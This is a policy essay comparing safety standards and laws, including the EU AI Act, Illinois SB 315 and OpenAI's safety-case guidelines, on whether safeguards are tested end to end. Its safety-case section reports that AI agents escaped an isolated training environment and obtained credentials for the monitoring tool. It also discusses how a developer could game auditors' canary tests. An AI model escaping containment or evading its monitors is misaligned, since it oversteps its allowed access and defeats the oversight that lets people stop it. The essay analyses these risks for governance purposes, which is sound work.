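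ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 to AI. It is voluntary, but developers who follow it have to connect the vehicle's safety requirements to those of the AI component and argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. They also monitor the component after release.

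The EU Machinery Regulation is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the maker follows recognised standards. The wording is ambiguous about models that were trained before sale and no longer change. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. A later modification that the maker did not plan can require a new assessment if it calls for new protective measures because it creates a hazard or increases a risk.

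In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the EU AI Act's own definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The blade camera qualifies, but a camera that just counts finished parts would qualify only if its failure could hurt someone, for instance by starting the blade.

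Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that serves as a safety component is "high-risk" if it belongs to a product on the Act's list and that product needs a third-party assessment. A chatbot's self-harm classifier might fit the definition of a safety component, but a chatbot is not ordinarily such a product. The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in listed products. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act where few of the duties apply directly. The European Commission must instead add comparable requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

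The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. These tests cover the AI system, which may be just the camera and its software, without the motor and brake. The requirement to test that the blade stops comes mainly from the rules for the machine.

The amended Act addresses the gap between suppliers and integrators. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. Component suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. This second duty does not cover most free, open-source tools, even though Liao found that a missing mapping in such a tool can prevent a detector from triggering its block.

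### What applies to a general AI product

The strictest EU wording on whether safeguards must work is in a new prohibition that applies from 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If such output is foreseeable and reproducible, the provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and must correct reported misuse. Parliament and Council list content filters and runtime guardrails among the possible measures. A filter that labelled the images but let them through would clearly not meet the requirement, but the law does not prescribe an end-to-end test.

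For other harms, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce systemic risks. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. Under the code, signatories assess whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people could bypass them, and update their report if its safety argument no longer holds. These duties fall on the model's provider and do not cover the online shop's connection between a guardrail and its refund tool.

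OpenAI describes its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers California's law on frontier AI. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring outside audits of the largest developers of frontier models. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Each year, a technically competent auditor must examine the developer's compliance and internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the auditor and developer may not have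 a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

What an audit covers depends largely on what the developer has promised. If its published framework says that a classifier screens requests for help with weapons, the auditor might accept the classifier's accuracy results and the company's records of reviewing them. Neither would reveal a route that bypasses the classifier. An auditor could send test requests, or canaries, through the product, but the law firms' accounts mention no duty to do so. Developers must also publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model, but a change to the surrounding software could still go unnoticed.

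### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It connects a claim to the evidence through explicit reasoning. For the fuel tank, the claim might be that an overflow will happen less than once in 10,000 years. The argument would be that the trip is needed once in ten years and fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Both numbers then need evidence, which must also account for the cable that no test covered.

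On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because new capabilities bring complexity that is hard to foresee.

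The case would have three technical parts. Alignment training should make the model less likely to try something harmful. Containment should stop an attempt from reaching outside systems, and monitoring should detect the attempt so that staff or software can stop the run. Suppose one run in 100 includes an escape attempt, containment fails against one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, about one run in 100,000 has an undetected escape.

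The failures may not be independent. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool after leaving their isolated environment. If escaped agents could evade monitoring half the time, the figure would rise fivefold, to one run in 20,000. Separate tests of containment and monitoring would not reveal this dependence. A tester would need to start with an agent that has already escaped and check whether monitoring still leads to its being stopped.

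OpenAI's guidelines include checks on the argument itself. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not help write the argument writes a dissent looking for its weaknesses. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to verify the evidence. If a new problem might invalidate the argument, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing the affected runs. An urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time should pause the run automatically.

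These are OpenAI's own rules, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes they do not cover deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the rules but doubted they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count prevented attempts as incidents. Each attempt would then be treated as a real test of the safeguards, much as CERN treats its beam dumps.

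OpenAI has since built part of the enforcement. Under its Control Room system, every research job that runs AI agents needs an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop the job, and if Control Room is unavailable, all requests fail closed. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop. A program that an agent had already started might keep running.

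OpenAI also replayed records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is good evidence about detection, but it cannot show whether staff who let the test continue in June would now stop it.

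In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI promises that for released products it will evaluate models and safeguards at each stage and judge whether the combined protections are sufficient. It requires a safety review before the next stage. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to reach the internet from its training systems, which comes close to an end-to-end test of containment.

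### The texts compared

| Text | Does it bind? | Integrated test or documented safeguard? | Who checks | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Voluntary, but regulators often rely on them | Integrated test | Independent assessors, sometimes in-house | Modification; proof-test schedule |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Integrated test, up to the vehicle | Independent reviewers, sometimes in-house | A change, after analysis of its effects |
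| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance only | Neither | Nobody | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Tests and a safety argument for the AI, within the vehicle | Developer and its assessors | A change, or problems after release |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, due from January 2027 | A working safety function; the method depends on the assessment route | Outside body for self-evolving safety components | Substantial modification |
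| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Test of the AI system, not always of the whole product | Provider or outside body | Substantial modification |
| EU ban on abusive images | Yes, from December 2026 | Safeguards that work, with no set test | Authorities | Reported misuse calls for correction |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Evaluation of safeguards, with no set test of every route | Developer, outside evaluators in many cases, and the EU's AI Office | The safety argument no longer holds |
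| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Documented safeguards and controls | Independent auditor | Every year; new report for a substantially modified model |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Company commitment | Documented argument, supported by tests | Senior leaders, an oversight committee and auditors | A problem that could invalidate the case |

### Should rules prescribe the test?

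The argument for prescribing end-to-end tests is that a company otherwise designs its own. If it forgets a route when writing its framework, it will probably forget the same route when testing, and an audit against the framework may miss it too. Results from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI has made a related argument for international standards, which it says could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*).

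A company that delays a release to test every route can lose customers to one that doesn't, which strengthens the argument for common standards. OpenAI paused some of its work in September for safety reasons and cites the cost of the pause as a reason for such standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In November, OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, but left open how anyone would enforce this.

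The argument for letting developers choose the method is that they know their products and that the products change quickly. A regulator's list of routes could be out of date before it took effect. The EU's experience supports this concern, because late technical standards were one reason it postponed the high-risk duties. It also dropped a planned compulsory template for post-sale monitoring so that companies could adapt the monitoring to their own organisation.

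A developer could also pass a fixed test by writing a special rule for the canary that every auditor sends. Even staff who do not intend to cheat may stop looking for faults that the official procedure does not cover.

These objections apply mostly to rules that specify prompts or tools, and much less to a rule that specifies where a test must begin and end. A regulator could require a developer to show, for each safeguard it relies on, that a harmful input on any covered route triggers the promised action in the released product. The developer would choose the method, repeat the test after relevant changes and give the auditor the records. US nuclear plants have worked under a similar rule for their overlapping tests.

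Such a rule would cost more than a review of documents, and auditors would need enough access to choose some of the inputs themselves. They would also have to check how companies interpreted "every route", because Duane Arnold's operator apparently read "all relays and contacts" as excluding some of them.
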